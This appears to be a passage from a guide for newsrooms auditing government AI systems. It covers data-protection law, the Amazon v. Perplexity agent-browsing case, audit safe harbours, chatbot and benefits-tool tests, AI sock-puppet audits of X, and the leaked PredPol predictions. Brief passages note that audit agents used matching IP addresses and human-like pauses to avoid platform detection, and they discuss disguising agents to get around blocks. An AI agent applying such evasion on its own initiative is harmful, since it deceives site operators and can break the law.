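The British journalism exemption covers processing personal data with a view to publication, if the publisher reasonably believes both that publication would be in the public interest and that following a particular rule would be incompatible with the journalism. For example, it can remove a newsroom's duty to tell an agency's staff that it is collecting data about them, but not its duty to keep that data secure. NGOs may also be able to use the exemption. In 2014 the Information Commissioner accepted that the campaign group Global Witness could rely on an earlier version.

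The research exemption is narrower. It can let researchers reuse data, keep it longer and sometimes refuse individuals' requests for access, provided they apply safeguards such as replacing names with codes. It does not by itself make collecting the data lawful. EU law has similar research rules, and it tells member states to create exemptions for journalism and academic expression. The scope of these exemptions differs between countries, which matters for a newsroom that wants to store Dutch, Spanish and German records together.

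In Britain, it is a separate offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. Journalists have a defence if they reasonably believed that obtaining the data was justified in the public interest. This defence could apply to leaked files, but it doesn't cover breaking into a computer, which falls under the Computer Misuse Act.

If a newsroom uses an AI agent that runs on another company's servers, that company also processes the data, so British and EU law require a contract with it. Moving the data abroad may require further safeguards. The simplest precaution is to have the agent discard names before it saves anything.

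### When an AI agent does the browsing

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, American courts considered who is responsible for an AI agent's browsing. The case concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an assistant that can search Amazon for a user. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. The requests to Amazon come from the user's own browser.

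Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity refused to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and on 9 March 2026 a trial judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. She found that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

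On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claims under the CFAA or the equivalent California law. On 10 September, the court refused to change the ruling, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

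McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, they did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. The Software & Information Industry Association, which supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is answerable for it (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

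The ruling protects the company that makes the agent more than the auditor who uses it. If the user is the one accessing the website, then a newsroom that sends an agent to a benefits portal has itself accessed the portal. In a footnote, the court also preserves Amazon's power to bind its users through terms of service. The newsroom should therefore assume that it is as responsible for the agent's actions as it would be for a reporter's.

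Perplexity also benefited because its servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Many agents instead browse from the AI company's own servers, and Ropes & Gray warns that a court might treat that design differently. Running the agent through the newsroom's own browser also makes it easier for an auditor to keep a full record.

The Ninth Circuit allowed Comet to continue even though Perplexity had refused to label it as an agent, but only because Perplexity had not accessed the site at all. The court didn't rule on whether an agent must identify itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. An agent that chats with a caseworker probably interacts with a person in that sense, but one that reads a web page doesn't.

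Announcing every automated visit could spoil an audit, because the agency might block the agent or treat it differently. Disguising the agent to get around a block is riskier, since it suggests the auditor knew the visit was unwelcome. A reasonable compromise is to use an ordinary browser, respect any block and file a dated test plan with a lawyer beforehand.

An agent can also take a step that nobody intended. If told to find out how a portal treats single parents, it might complete the form and submit it. The newsroom could then have to convince a prosecutor that it did not knowingly make a false statement. Blocking the submit button in the software is safer than asking the agent not to press it. British law offers no obvious protection either, because the Computer Misuse Act applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function", which fits someone who starts an agent.

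### The missing right of access in EU law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets researchers demand data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook. It gives them no such right over government systems, such as a welfare office's fraud model. Researchers who meet conditions on independence and data security can apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study risks to society. Detailed rules have governed these applications since October 2025. A wider group, including researchers at non-profits, can seek data that is already public on the platform.

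The AI Act gives outsiders no matching right, even though it classes many welfare and policing systems as high-risk. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues proposed amending it so that researchers and civil society can access data and models and conduct audits, at least for high-risk systems. They also want NGOs and investigative journalists to receive platform data, because the existing scheme favours accredited researchers. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, but did not include such a right for outsiders.

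Freedom of information laws give outsiders some access to government records, whereas no similar laws covered platforms. But requests under these laws mostly yield existing documents, often without the individual records that an audit needs, and the laws don't require an agency to let anyone run a test.

The AI Act gives outsiders some indirect routes. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand the documentation of a high-risk system. If the documentation is insufficient, these bodies can ask the market regulator to organise a technical test. Anyone can complain to that regulator, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation. A newsroom could bring its early findings to an equality body and suggest what to test, though it couldn't force the body to act or to share the results. Outsiders would also need to check when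 these powers apply to a particular system, because delays have been proposed.

### Whether the law should protect good-faith auditors

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to independent researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith research that follows published rules. A technical safe harbour would stop it from closing researchers' accounts for testing its models. Government agencies could adopt only part of this proposal. A welfare office could promise not to enforce its website's terms against auditors, but it couldn't promise that a prosecutor would ignore a false application filed as a test.

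Governments have protected people who look for security flaws more readily than people who look for discrimination or mistakes. The US Justice Department's policy tells prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research, which it defines as finding or fixing a security flaw. An audit of a chatbot's benefits advice would not qualify. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend that research into AI bias and similar faults be exempt from the rule against bypassing digital locks, concluding that the rule was not the main obstacle the researchers faced. In December 2025 Britain's security minister said he wanted a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act, but again for people who find and report vulnerabilities.

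The strongest precedent for agencies is a requirement, in place since 2020, that American federal civilian agencies publish rules for reporting security flaws. The rules must include a commitment not to pursue legal action over research that follows them in good faith. An agency could extend this commitment to research on wrong or discriminatory answers from its chatbots without waiting for a new law.

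Government economists developed the original audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Hartmann and colleagues note. Those studies often compared how landlords treated matched applicants. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties organisation, argued in a brief for *Van Buren* that online testing is necessary to uncover discrimination and enforce civil rights laws. If software now sorts applicants as landlords or clerks once did, a ban on fictitious applicants would protect the software from a test that governments have used on people.

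Agencies have reasonable objections to outsiders testing live services. A fraudster caught with five false identities could claim to be conducting research. The Justice Department raised a similar concern in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, warning that claiming to do security research "is not a free pass" for bad faith. Repeated tests might also reveal how to get past identity checks or which answers avoid an investigation. A poorly designed test could expose real claimants' data or take caseworkers' time away from people who need money that week.

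Most of these objections concern false applications rather than questions to a public chatbot, so a safe harbour need not treat them alike. For chatbots, a limit on the number of queries and a ban on collecting residents' data would probably be enough. For applications, auditors could register their invented identities in advance with an ombudsman or audit office that keeps them secret from the agency. They would have to withdraw each application before payment. A fraudster could not register after being caught, and the agency would not know which cases to treat well. Without such a scheme, auditors have to decide for themselves which acts are worth the risk:

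| Act | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages slowly | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk; check database rights | Go ahead |
| Asking an open chatbot hypothetical questions | Low risk | Low risk at a modest pace | Low risk | Go ahead and keep a log |
| Storing personal data | Few general limits on newsrooms | Lawful with a basis or exemption, and good security | Similar, but journalism exemptions differ by country | Collect little and write down why |
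| Breaking a public site's terms | Charges unlikely; civil claim possible | Unsettled | Mainly a contract matter | Get advice first |
| Posing as an invented resident, with no identity check | Low under the CFAA; false-statement risk with a federal agency | Fraud unlikely without gain or loss | Depends on national law | Use hypothetical wording if possible; otherwise get advice |
| Continuing after a block or written demand to stop | Possible crime | Hard to claim consent | Possible crime if it infringes a security measure | Stop and call a lawyer |
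| Using a false identity number or another person's account | High risk | High risk | High risk | Don't |
| Submitting a false application | Up to five years in prison under federal law | Possible offence even without gain | Depends on national law; high risk | Don't; follow real applicants instead |

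## Testing public services with simulated users

An auditor doesn't need the agency's cooperation to pose as an ordinary user of an open service. Researchers used this method to test people for decades before they used it to test software.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, two people who differ in one respect make the same request, and the auditor compares what each gets. The early housing studies sent testers in person. Researchers later switched to letters, which cost less and are easier to keep identical. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to American employers. CVs with typically white names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

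In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) ran the same kind of test on American public offices. In March and April 2015 they emailed 19,079 of them, mostly school districts, libraries and sheriffs' offices. Some emails asked only for opening hours, while others asked a slightly harder question, such as which documents a parent needs to enrol a child in school. Each email gave the sender's name three times, as Jake Mueller, Greg Walsh, DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington. The researchers assigned the names at random within each state and type of office, so that emails with white-sounding and Black-sounding names went to similar offices.

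Almost 72% of the emails with white names got a reply. The rate for Black names was almost 4 percentage points lower, and the replies were less likely to be cordial. Sheriffs' offices had a particularly large gap. A distinctively Black name might suggest to some recipients that the sender is poor, so the researchers sent a second wave of emails that mentioned the sender's occupation. The results of this wave suggested that hostility to Black senders was an important cause of the gap.

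This design can show discrimination across thousands of offices but not in any single office, since one unanswered email proves nothing. Software is easier to test individually because an auditor can put the same question to one chatbot hundreds of times under each name and compare its answers. But a chatbot nearly always replies, so the auditor has to grade the replies instead of counting them.

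Simulated users can also measure a service without comparing groups. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) recount in *Due Process on Hold* that staff of the US senator Elizabeth Warren phoned the Social Security Administration every hour and found that only half the calls reached a person. They note that a drawback of such "mystery shoppers", which the American tax service once used on its own phone lines, is that their questions are artificial and may not be the ones callers really have.

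### Invented households in a screening tool

A benefits screening tool is an online questionnaire that tells a household which benefits it may qualify for before it makes a full application. Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic tested one in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2020). Their method has four steps:

1. Invent households, in their case modelled on census data.
2. Have a program enter each household into the tool and save the result.
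3. Translate the official eligibility rules into code, and run the same households through it.
4. List the households for which the tool and the code disagree.

They found major errors, each with an example household that anybody could enter to reproduce it. Such errors are otherwise hard to find. A screening result isn't an official decision, so it leaves no paper trail, and a family wrongly told it doesn't qualify may never apply.

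Most screening tools apply fixed rules, so they are not government AI systems in the sense used here, but the method would work just as well on a learned model that anyone can query. An AI agent could now write the form-filling program and a first version of the rules. The third step needs the most care, because a mistake in the auditor's code looks the same as a mistake in the tool. Someone who knows benefits law should check every disagreement before the newsroom publishes it.

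### New York's MyCity chatbot

A chatbot accepts any question, so an auditor can't list every possible input. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to the local news site THE CITY (2024). In March 2024, the site and a partner newsroom published the chatbot's answers to their questions about local rules.

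Many of the answers were wrong, and some would have led businesses to break the law. According to VICE, the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that another answer suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

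These findings were strong because they were easy to check. An answer that contradicts city law is wrong no matter who asked the question, so the reporters didn't have to compare groups of users or inspect the model. But a list of bad answers doesn't give an error rate, which requires asking a fixed set of questions and counting every answer, including the correct ones.

The city left the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems, and that the site had added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. In a December 2025 audit of the wider MyCity programme, the New York City Comptroller (2025) found that the chatbot did not consistently give accurate or reliable information. The city's technology office disagreed with all of the audit's recommendations.

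In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that he wanted to end it to help close a budget gap. His spokeswoman told StateScoop that a member of his transition team had seen the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. The journalists' evidence had this effect only after 22 months and a change of mayor.

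### Unemployment chatbots in 25 states

In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) searched American states' websites for chatbots that could help people claim unemployment insurance, and found them in 25 states. They asked each chatbot the same three questions, in increasing order of difficulty, and counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did.

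| Question | Helpful answers, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 |
| What documents do I need? | 8 |
| Am I eligible if I quit because of health issues? | 6 |

Georgia had claimed that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents. New York State's labour department had won an award for its chatbot, which answered none of the three questions. New Jersey's chatbot replied to the question about documents with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which a claimant could take to mean that no benefits were available.

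Most of these chatbots matched questions to prepared answers. Five appeared to use generative AI, meaning that a language model wrote the answer, and these did much better. The researchers gave them a further 11 questions, which included invented claimants' circumstances and points on which state laws differ:

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
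| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Most of the problems involved calculations and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly explained that a claimant's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times those in their best quarter. But it then concluded that $7,000 in total earnings was not enough for a claimant who had earned $3,000 in their best quarter, when the rule required only $4,500. Such a mistake could discourage a claimant from applying, and under American law people generally can't hold an agency to wrong advice from its staff. Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbot advice the same way.

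This is direct evidence about government systems, and reporters could repeat the test in an afternoon. But the sample is small, and a chatbot that was right only three quarters of the time would still get at least 10 out of 11 about one time in five. The results go out of date quickly. Nevada's chatbot disappeared between the researchers' first round in August 2024 and their second in July 2025, and Indiana's had given several wrong answers in the first round.

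A fair audit should also measure how well human staff do the same job. Ho and colleagues cite checks of the American tax service's phone line, where 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete in 1987 and 9% were wrong in 2008. They found no such figures for unemployment call centres, so nobody can say whether Indiana's chatbot gives better or worse answers than call centre staff.

### Question sets written by AI

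A language model can write thousands of questions and answers from a government's own web pages. Two research teams have published large sets of this kind. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) covers the United Kingdom. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers Canada, the United States and Australia, with equal numbers of pages from national, state or provincial, and local bodies.

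| | CitizenQuery-UK | CIVI |
|---|---|---|
| Source pages | 2,781 from gov.uk | 576, chosen by experts |
| Questions | 22,066, with open answers | 4,097, each with eight options |
| Model that wrote them | Qwen 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Human checks | Three people read a sample of 100 | Two people read every question |
| Models tested | 11 | 10, all able to search the web |
| Highest score | 0.87 out of 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
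| Lowest score | 0.75, Kimi K2 | 45.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in one test and last in the other, mostly, it seems, because of how the two tests mark answers. In CIVI, one or more of the eight options are right, and a model scores only if it picks exactly the right set. CitizenQuery instead breaks a model's answer into separate claims and has another model check each claim against a reference answer. Precision, *P*, is the share of the claims that the reference supports. Recall, *R*, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

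F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, may have scored answers too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 made on average nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. Even with perfect recall, a score of 0.87 requires a precision of about 0.77. If a reference had ten facts, the model would have made about 27 claims, and those ten facts would have to support about 21 of them. The judge probably marked some claims as supported when the reference didn't contain them. Majithia and colleagues also tested the same Llama model's answers, and they acknowledge that it may have scored its own answers too high.

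CIVI's marking is more reliable, and its researchers also tested why models failed. They repeated each question a model had got wrong, this time supplying the correct web page, to tell whether the model had misread the page or had never retrieved it. On average, 72% of the errors came from answering without searching or from failing to find the right page. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on national questions to 56.7% on local ones, which is a concern for anyone who asks a general chatbot about a city's benefits.

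Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 CIVI questions. Most residents would probably be less patient. The volunteers were people the researchers knew, and developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller.

Both studies tested general models of the kind people use at home, not an agency's own chatbot. An agency may build its chatbot on one of these models, but it adds its own instructions and documents, which can make the answers better or worse. The scores therefore don't show whether any particular government chatbot is accurate.

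The newsroom in the welfare city could still write its questions the same way. It could have a model write 300 questions from the benefits office's pages, have a welfare adviser check them, and put them to the office's chatbot. The adviser should check the expected answers against the law as well as the pages, because if a page is out of date and the chatbot draws on it, the chatbot's wrong answer will match the answer sheet. Both projects wrote each question from a single page, which probably makes the set too easy. Real claimants often have several circumstances at once, such as a disabled child, a part-time job and a recent move, and the rules for these may be on different pages.

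### AI-driven sock puppets on X

A list of questions is enough to test a chatbot that keeps no memory of earlier conversations. Other services adapt to what a user does over days or weeks, so an auditor needs simulated users that behave consistently for that long. In older audits, simulated users, or "sock puppets", followed a script, such as liking every post from a set list of accounts. An AI agent can read each post and react as its assigned character might.

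The strongest study of this kind is by Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They tested X, the social network, so the results would have to be carried over to a government system. They wrote 14 personas from American census data and a survey-based classification of political views. Each persona was a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that set out a person's age, sex, home, race, education and politics. For every persona the researchers planned 80 accounts in four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. Each of the others changed one thing that X could see or infer:

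- The location, through the account's internet address.
- The age, through the date of birth given at registration.
- The gender, through the display name.

The prompt stayed the same in all four groups. An account might therefore tell X that its owner was 70 while the agent behind it continued to act like a 35-year-old. If the 70-year-old's feed differed from the 35-year-old's, the difference had to come from X's response to the age, because both accounts followed the same rule for choosing what to click. The study estimates this quantity:

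Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

*Y* is the outcome, such as the share of posts that are political. *S* is the visible attribute, and *s₁* and *s₀* are its two values, such as 70 and 35. *π* is the persona's fixed prompt, and E is the average over all possible histories of the account. Δ is the change in the expected outcome when the same persona shows the platform a different value of *S*.

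The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting just after the American presidential election began. Each browsed X eight times a day, half the time in the feed that X's algorithm selects and half in the feed that lists posts by time. The agent could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The study describes 1,120 agents, the number planned, but only 826 ran because many accounts failed X's checks at registration. Together they recorded over 200,000 exposures, each one post shown to one account.

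The clearest result didn't depend on changing the simulated users' attributes. The algorithm's feed had a 39% higher rate of toxic posts and a 23% higher rate of right-leaning posts than the feed ordered by time. The rate of left-leaning posts didn't differ significantly.

Changing an attribute had little effect on average. Of 18 average effects, two looked significant, but neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. Morosini and colleagues then tested each persona separately and found that 26 of 252 effects were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. Some personas' feeds changed in one direction and some in the other. They call this analysis exploratory, which seems right because no group had more than 20 accounts.

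### When the model's biases cancel out

GPT-4o is an imperfect stand-in for a 35-year-old from Arizona. The researchers argue that this has little effect on comparisons between groups, because any "additive" bias cancels out. Suppose GPT-4o clicks on politics more than real people do, which adds 5 percentage points of political posts to every account's feed. The 70-year-old's feed would go from 32% to 37% political and the 35-year-old's from 30% to 35%, so the difference would still be 2 points.

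The argument is correct for a bias that adds the same amount to both accounts, but a feed that learns from clicks can easily multiply a difference instead. Suppose X starts by showing the older account slightly more politics. If both accounts are run by an agent that clicks on nearly every political post, the older account will click on more of them. X could respond by showing it still more, and a gap of 2 points could grow to 6. With real people who mostly scroll past political posts, the gap might never exceed the original 2 points.

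The study's data suggest that this is a real concern. The agents opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, which few people would do, and followed an author only 13 times in more than 243,000 decisions. The effect of an attribute also depended on the persona. If X responds to age differently for different kinds of user, an agent that behaves unlike any real user may produce an effect that no real user would experience.

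The biases can also fail to cancel if the agent reacts to the changed attribute. This was probably a small problem on X, where the agents received the text of each post but not their own profiles. But if a benefits portal greets the user by name on every page, an agent shown "Tyrone" instead of "Greg" might word its next message differently. The auditor would then be measuring the agent's response to the name along with the portal's.

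The estimate for X is therefore sound evidence that X treated these agents differently when their profiles changed but their behaviour did not. It is much weaker evidence of what happens to people. This problem nearly disappears for an ordinary benefits chatbot, because the auditor can send both versions of a single question word for word and no agent has to decide anything.

The closest government equivalent to X's feed might be a public employment service's website that recommends vacancies. Nobody appears to have tested one with AI-driven users. In *AuditAgent*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that operates a site through its buttons and menus and adapts when the layout changes. That would be useful on government forms that officials keep revising, but they designed the agent for recommendation platforms, and it would need testing on a public service. The accounts on X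 also used internet addresses in the right states and human-like pauses to avoid detection, and a newsroom would need legal advice before it did the same on a government site.

### A paired test of a benefits chatbot

Suppose the welfare city's newsroom wants to know whether the benefits chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect. There is reason to suspect that it does. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English than for people who said the same things in standard American English, though they did not test a benefits service.

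The reporters begin with 40 questions whose answers a welfare adviser has confirmed. They then prepare three versions of each, which must contain the same facts:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | If someone's hours were cut and they have not been paid since Friday, can they still get benefits? |
| Dialect | If somebody hours got cut and they ain't been paid since Friday, can they still get benefits? |
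| Casual | if someones hours were cut and they havent been paid since friday can they still get benefits |

The casual version, like the occupations in Giulietti and colleagues' second wave, is meant to rule out another explanation. If the chatbot does equally badly on the casual and dialect versions, it probably struggles with informal writing in general. Speakers of the dialect should write the dialect version, because a language model may produce a caricature, and other speakers should confirm that it sounds natural and means the same.

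The newsroom sends the dialect and casual versions five times each and the standard version ten times, for a total of 800 conversations. Each one starts in a new browser session with no history. The newsroom randomizes the order so that an update to the chatbot halfway through affects all the versions alike. A simple script should send the messages, because an AI agent might reword them.

Two people then grade each answer without seeing the question's wording. They record whether the answer is correct, whether it links to the application form, and whether it would discourage someone from applying. The last item matters as much as correctness because a correct answer can still discourage people.

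For each question, the reporters subtract the share of correct answers to the standard version from the share for the dialect version, then average the 40 differences. They also split the ten standard runs into two halves and compare them. Both halves use the same questions in the same wording, so any gap between them is due to chance. If the chatbot got 78% right in standard English, 77% in the casual version and 70% in dialect, and the two halves differed by 1 point, that would be good evidence of a dialect gap, though the newsroom should still calculate how often chance could produce a gap that large. If the halves differed by 6 points, the result would not be evidence of a dialect gap.

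A test of names works the same way, with a line such as "My name is Greg Walsh" in place of the dialect. It should use at least ten names for each group, because a single name may have associations of its own. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot, so the results may not reflect ordinary use. Giving a false name also carries the legal risks of making a false statement, whereas the dialect questions are hypothetical and state nothing false.

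### People with no records

No version of this test would work on the city's fraud model, even with a better agent, because an invented resident has no file for the model to score. If the newsroom somehow entered an invented person into the system, it would learn only how the model treats an empty file.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can go further than a reporter because its staff have official authority to submit invented applications. For years it has applied for subsidised health insurance on the federal marketplace in the names of people who don't exist. In its 2014 tests, 11 of 12 applicants obtained coverage. Preliminary results published in December 2025 show that the marketplace approved all four of the applicants GAO invented for 2024. Of the 20 it invented for 2025, 18 still had coverage in September 2025, and their subsidies totalled more than $10,000 a month.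 GAO warns that so few cases can't show how common fraud is.

Even GAO's test covers only part of a system. GAO wanted to learn what happens when an application to the marketplace doesn't match official records, and it did. But its simulated applicants had no past claims or earnings, so the same method couldn't test a model that calculates risk scores from that history.

To test a fraud model with invented people, someone would have to create complete histories for them and have the agency score those histories in a copy of the system. An audit office might be able to order that. Reporters could only ask for the agency's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports did so in Amsterdam, where officials agreed to run its tests on real records. If the agency refuses, reporters have to find people who already have a file and are willing to share what the agency has sent them.

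## Collecting evidence from websites and from affected people

An agency that refuses a records request may already have published some of the evidence on its website. Individuals see other evidence when they fill in an online form or receive a letter about their own case. Outsiders can collect both kinds without the agency's help, but they get only what it has revealed, deliberately or by accident.

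### Crime predictions on an open server

PredPol was software that American police used to decide where to patrol. It predicted when and where crimes would happen from past crime data, and marked each prediction on a map as a box 500 feet square. Critics expected it to send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already policed most. Its maker replied that the software used no data on race. Few outsiders could test either claim, because the company had never released the predictions.

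A reporter at Gizmodo, a technology news site, found some of the Los Angeles police department's PredPol reports in an Amazon storage folder. According to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*, he altered the web addresses to look for more and found nearly eight million predictions. The Markup (2021), which analysed the predictions with Gizmodo, explains that the department's public website linked to the folder, which had no password. The reporters downloaded everything in June 2020 and again in January 2021. The folder has since been secured.

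The download held 7.8 million predictions for 70 places. Some were unrelated to American policing, such as one customer's predictions of oil theft in Venezuela and another's of protests in Bahrain. The reporters kept the 38 American city and county forces with at least six months of data. They then confirmed when each force had used the software, through the force itself, contracts or news reports, and removed any predictions outside those dates, which left 5.9 million.

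Each report's HTML code gave the date, time and location of its predictions. The reporters matched the locations to census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the residents of the most and least targeted areas. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that PredPol targeted less than the median area, or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places and most Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, the most targeted areas had a disproportionate share of low-income households.

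A block group is much bigger than a PredPol box, so a box in a mostly Black area might have covered a white street, or the reverse. The reporters checked this with older, more detailed census data for areas whose population had barely changed. In about two thirds of those areas, the predictions clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents, so the main analysis probably hadn't exaggerated the gap.

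The company, by then called Geolitica, said the reports "appeared to be" its own but called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". It said the files of at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", generated for internal tests after a department had stopped using the software. These could have ruined the analysis, but the reporters had already removed predictions from outside the period when each department used the software. The company also said that one Texas department had set up too many shifts and received duplicate predictions. The reporters kept those because the police had received them.

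The company's chief executive gave a better explanation, saying that areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The predictions alone can't show whether he was right, or how officers used the predictions. The reporters made more than 100 records requests to 43 agencies, but only 11 supplied arrest data, and nearly all refused to release the logs of officers' visits to the boxes. The analysis is therefore strong evidence of where the software directed police, but it reveals almost nothing about whether they went there. It also couldn't test the predictions' accuracy, which The Markup examined separately in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

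An AI agent could now write the code to extract the predictions and match them to the census in a small fraction of the time. It would help less with confirming the dates, which depended on people answering questions and which answered the company's main objection to the finding. A reporter and a lawyer should decide whether to guess at addresses that no page links to, so an agent should have a fixed list of sites and folders it may open.

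Most scraping is routine. A newsroom might save every decision that a benefits tribunal publishes, or save a portal's help pages once a week. The usual danger is that the scraper misses some pages and nobody notices. If the site lists 4,210 decisions and the scraper has saved 3,900, the program may still finish without an error, so it should compare the two numbers at the end of each run. The missing decisions may well be the oldest or the scanned ones, which would distort any analysis of how decisions have changed.

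### An agent that walks through online forms

Saving pages doesn't show how hard a service is to use. A form may ask for a document only on its fifth screen, or send the applicant back to the start. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could go through such steps and recognise manipulative design ("dark patterns").

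The researchers used the websites of 456 companies on California's register of data brokers, which are businesses that collect and sell personal information. Californian law requires data brokers to register with the state and lets people ask a business what data it holds about them. On each working site, the agent had to find out how to request one's data, open the form and reveal all its fields, without submitting it.

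People did the job first. A researcher in California went through 100 randomly chosen sites, using their own personal details and recording the screen. Two people then shared the labelling of the recordings for manipulative design. They asked whether each site broke a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how this hindered the user.

The two labellers worked separately on the first 20 sites. Sun and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

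κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 80% of labels and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa would be 50%. Their first kappa was 51.9%. They discussed their disagreements, labelled another 20 sites and reached 73.7%. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 sites alone.

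The researchers checked the agent against the human labels for these 100 sites, which served as the ground-truth sample. They tested it on the eight patterns that occurred at least 20 times, such as demands for excessive identification, contradictory instructions on different pages, and links that led somewhere unexpected. The agent ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer models now outperform, and read both the pages' code and screenshots.

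The researchers tried four prompts, each adding something to the one before:

| What the prompt contained | Precision | Recall | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and definitions of the eight patterns | 61.0% | 60.1% | 78.1% |
| An instruction to act as an auditor | 49.9% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Example cases for each pattern | 79.9% | 74.0% | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning for each example | 88.0% | 74.4% | 98.5% |

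Telling the agent that it was an auditor helped it find more of the real patterns, but half of the patterns it flagged were now wrong. Giving it examples helped most. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples gave the best figures, though the improvement over examples alone was small enough to be due to chance.

Those figures probably overstate how well the agent performs. The researchers wrote many of the examples from the same 100 sites they then used to test it. They removed the details that identified each site, but the agent had still seen the kinds of trick that appeared in the test. They had no human labels for the other 356 sites, so its accuracy there is unknown.

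The accuracy figures also exclude failed runs. The agent's software reported finishing on 95% of the labelled sites and 89% of the others. When the researchers required the agent to report specific problems and counted runs with those problems as failures, completion fell to 87% and 79%. If the labelled sites it failed on had as many patterns on average as the rest, it found about 65% of all the patterns, not 74.4%.

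Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into six kinds:

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automation instability | 26.7% | The browser crashed, the network failed or time ran out |
| Security barriers | 25.8% | A CAPTCHA or other defence against bots stopped the agent |
| Interaction failure | 24.4% | The agent reached the form but didn't reveal all of it, for example by never pressing "next" |
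| Navigation failure | 10.1% | The agent couldn't find a way to make the request |
| Content format | 7.8% | The instructions were in a file the agent couldn't read or a link it couldn't follow |
| Agent instability | 5.1% | The agent's own plan or output was incomplete or garbled |

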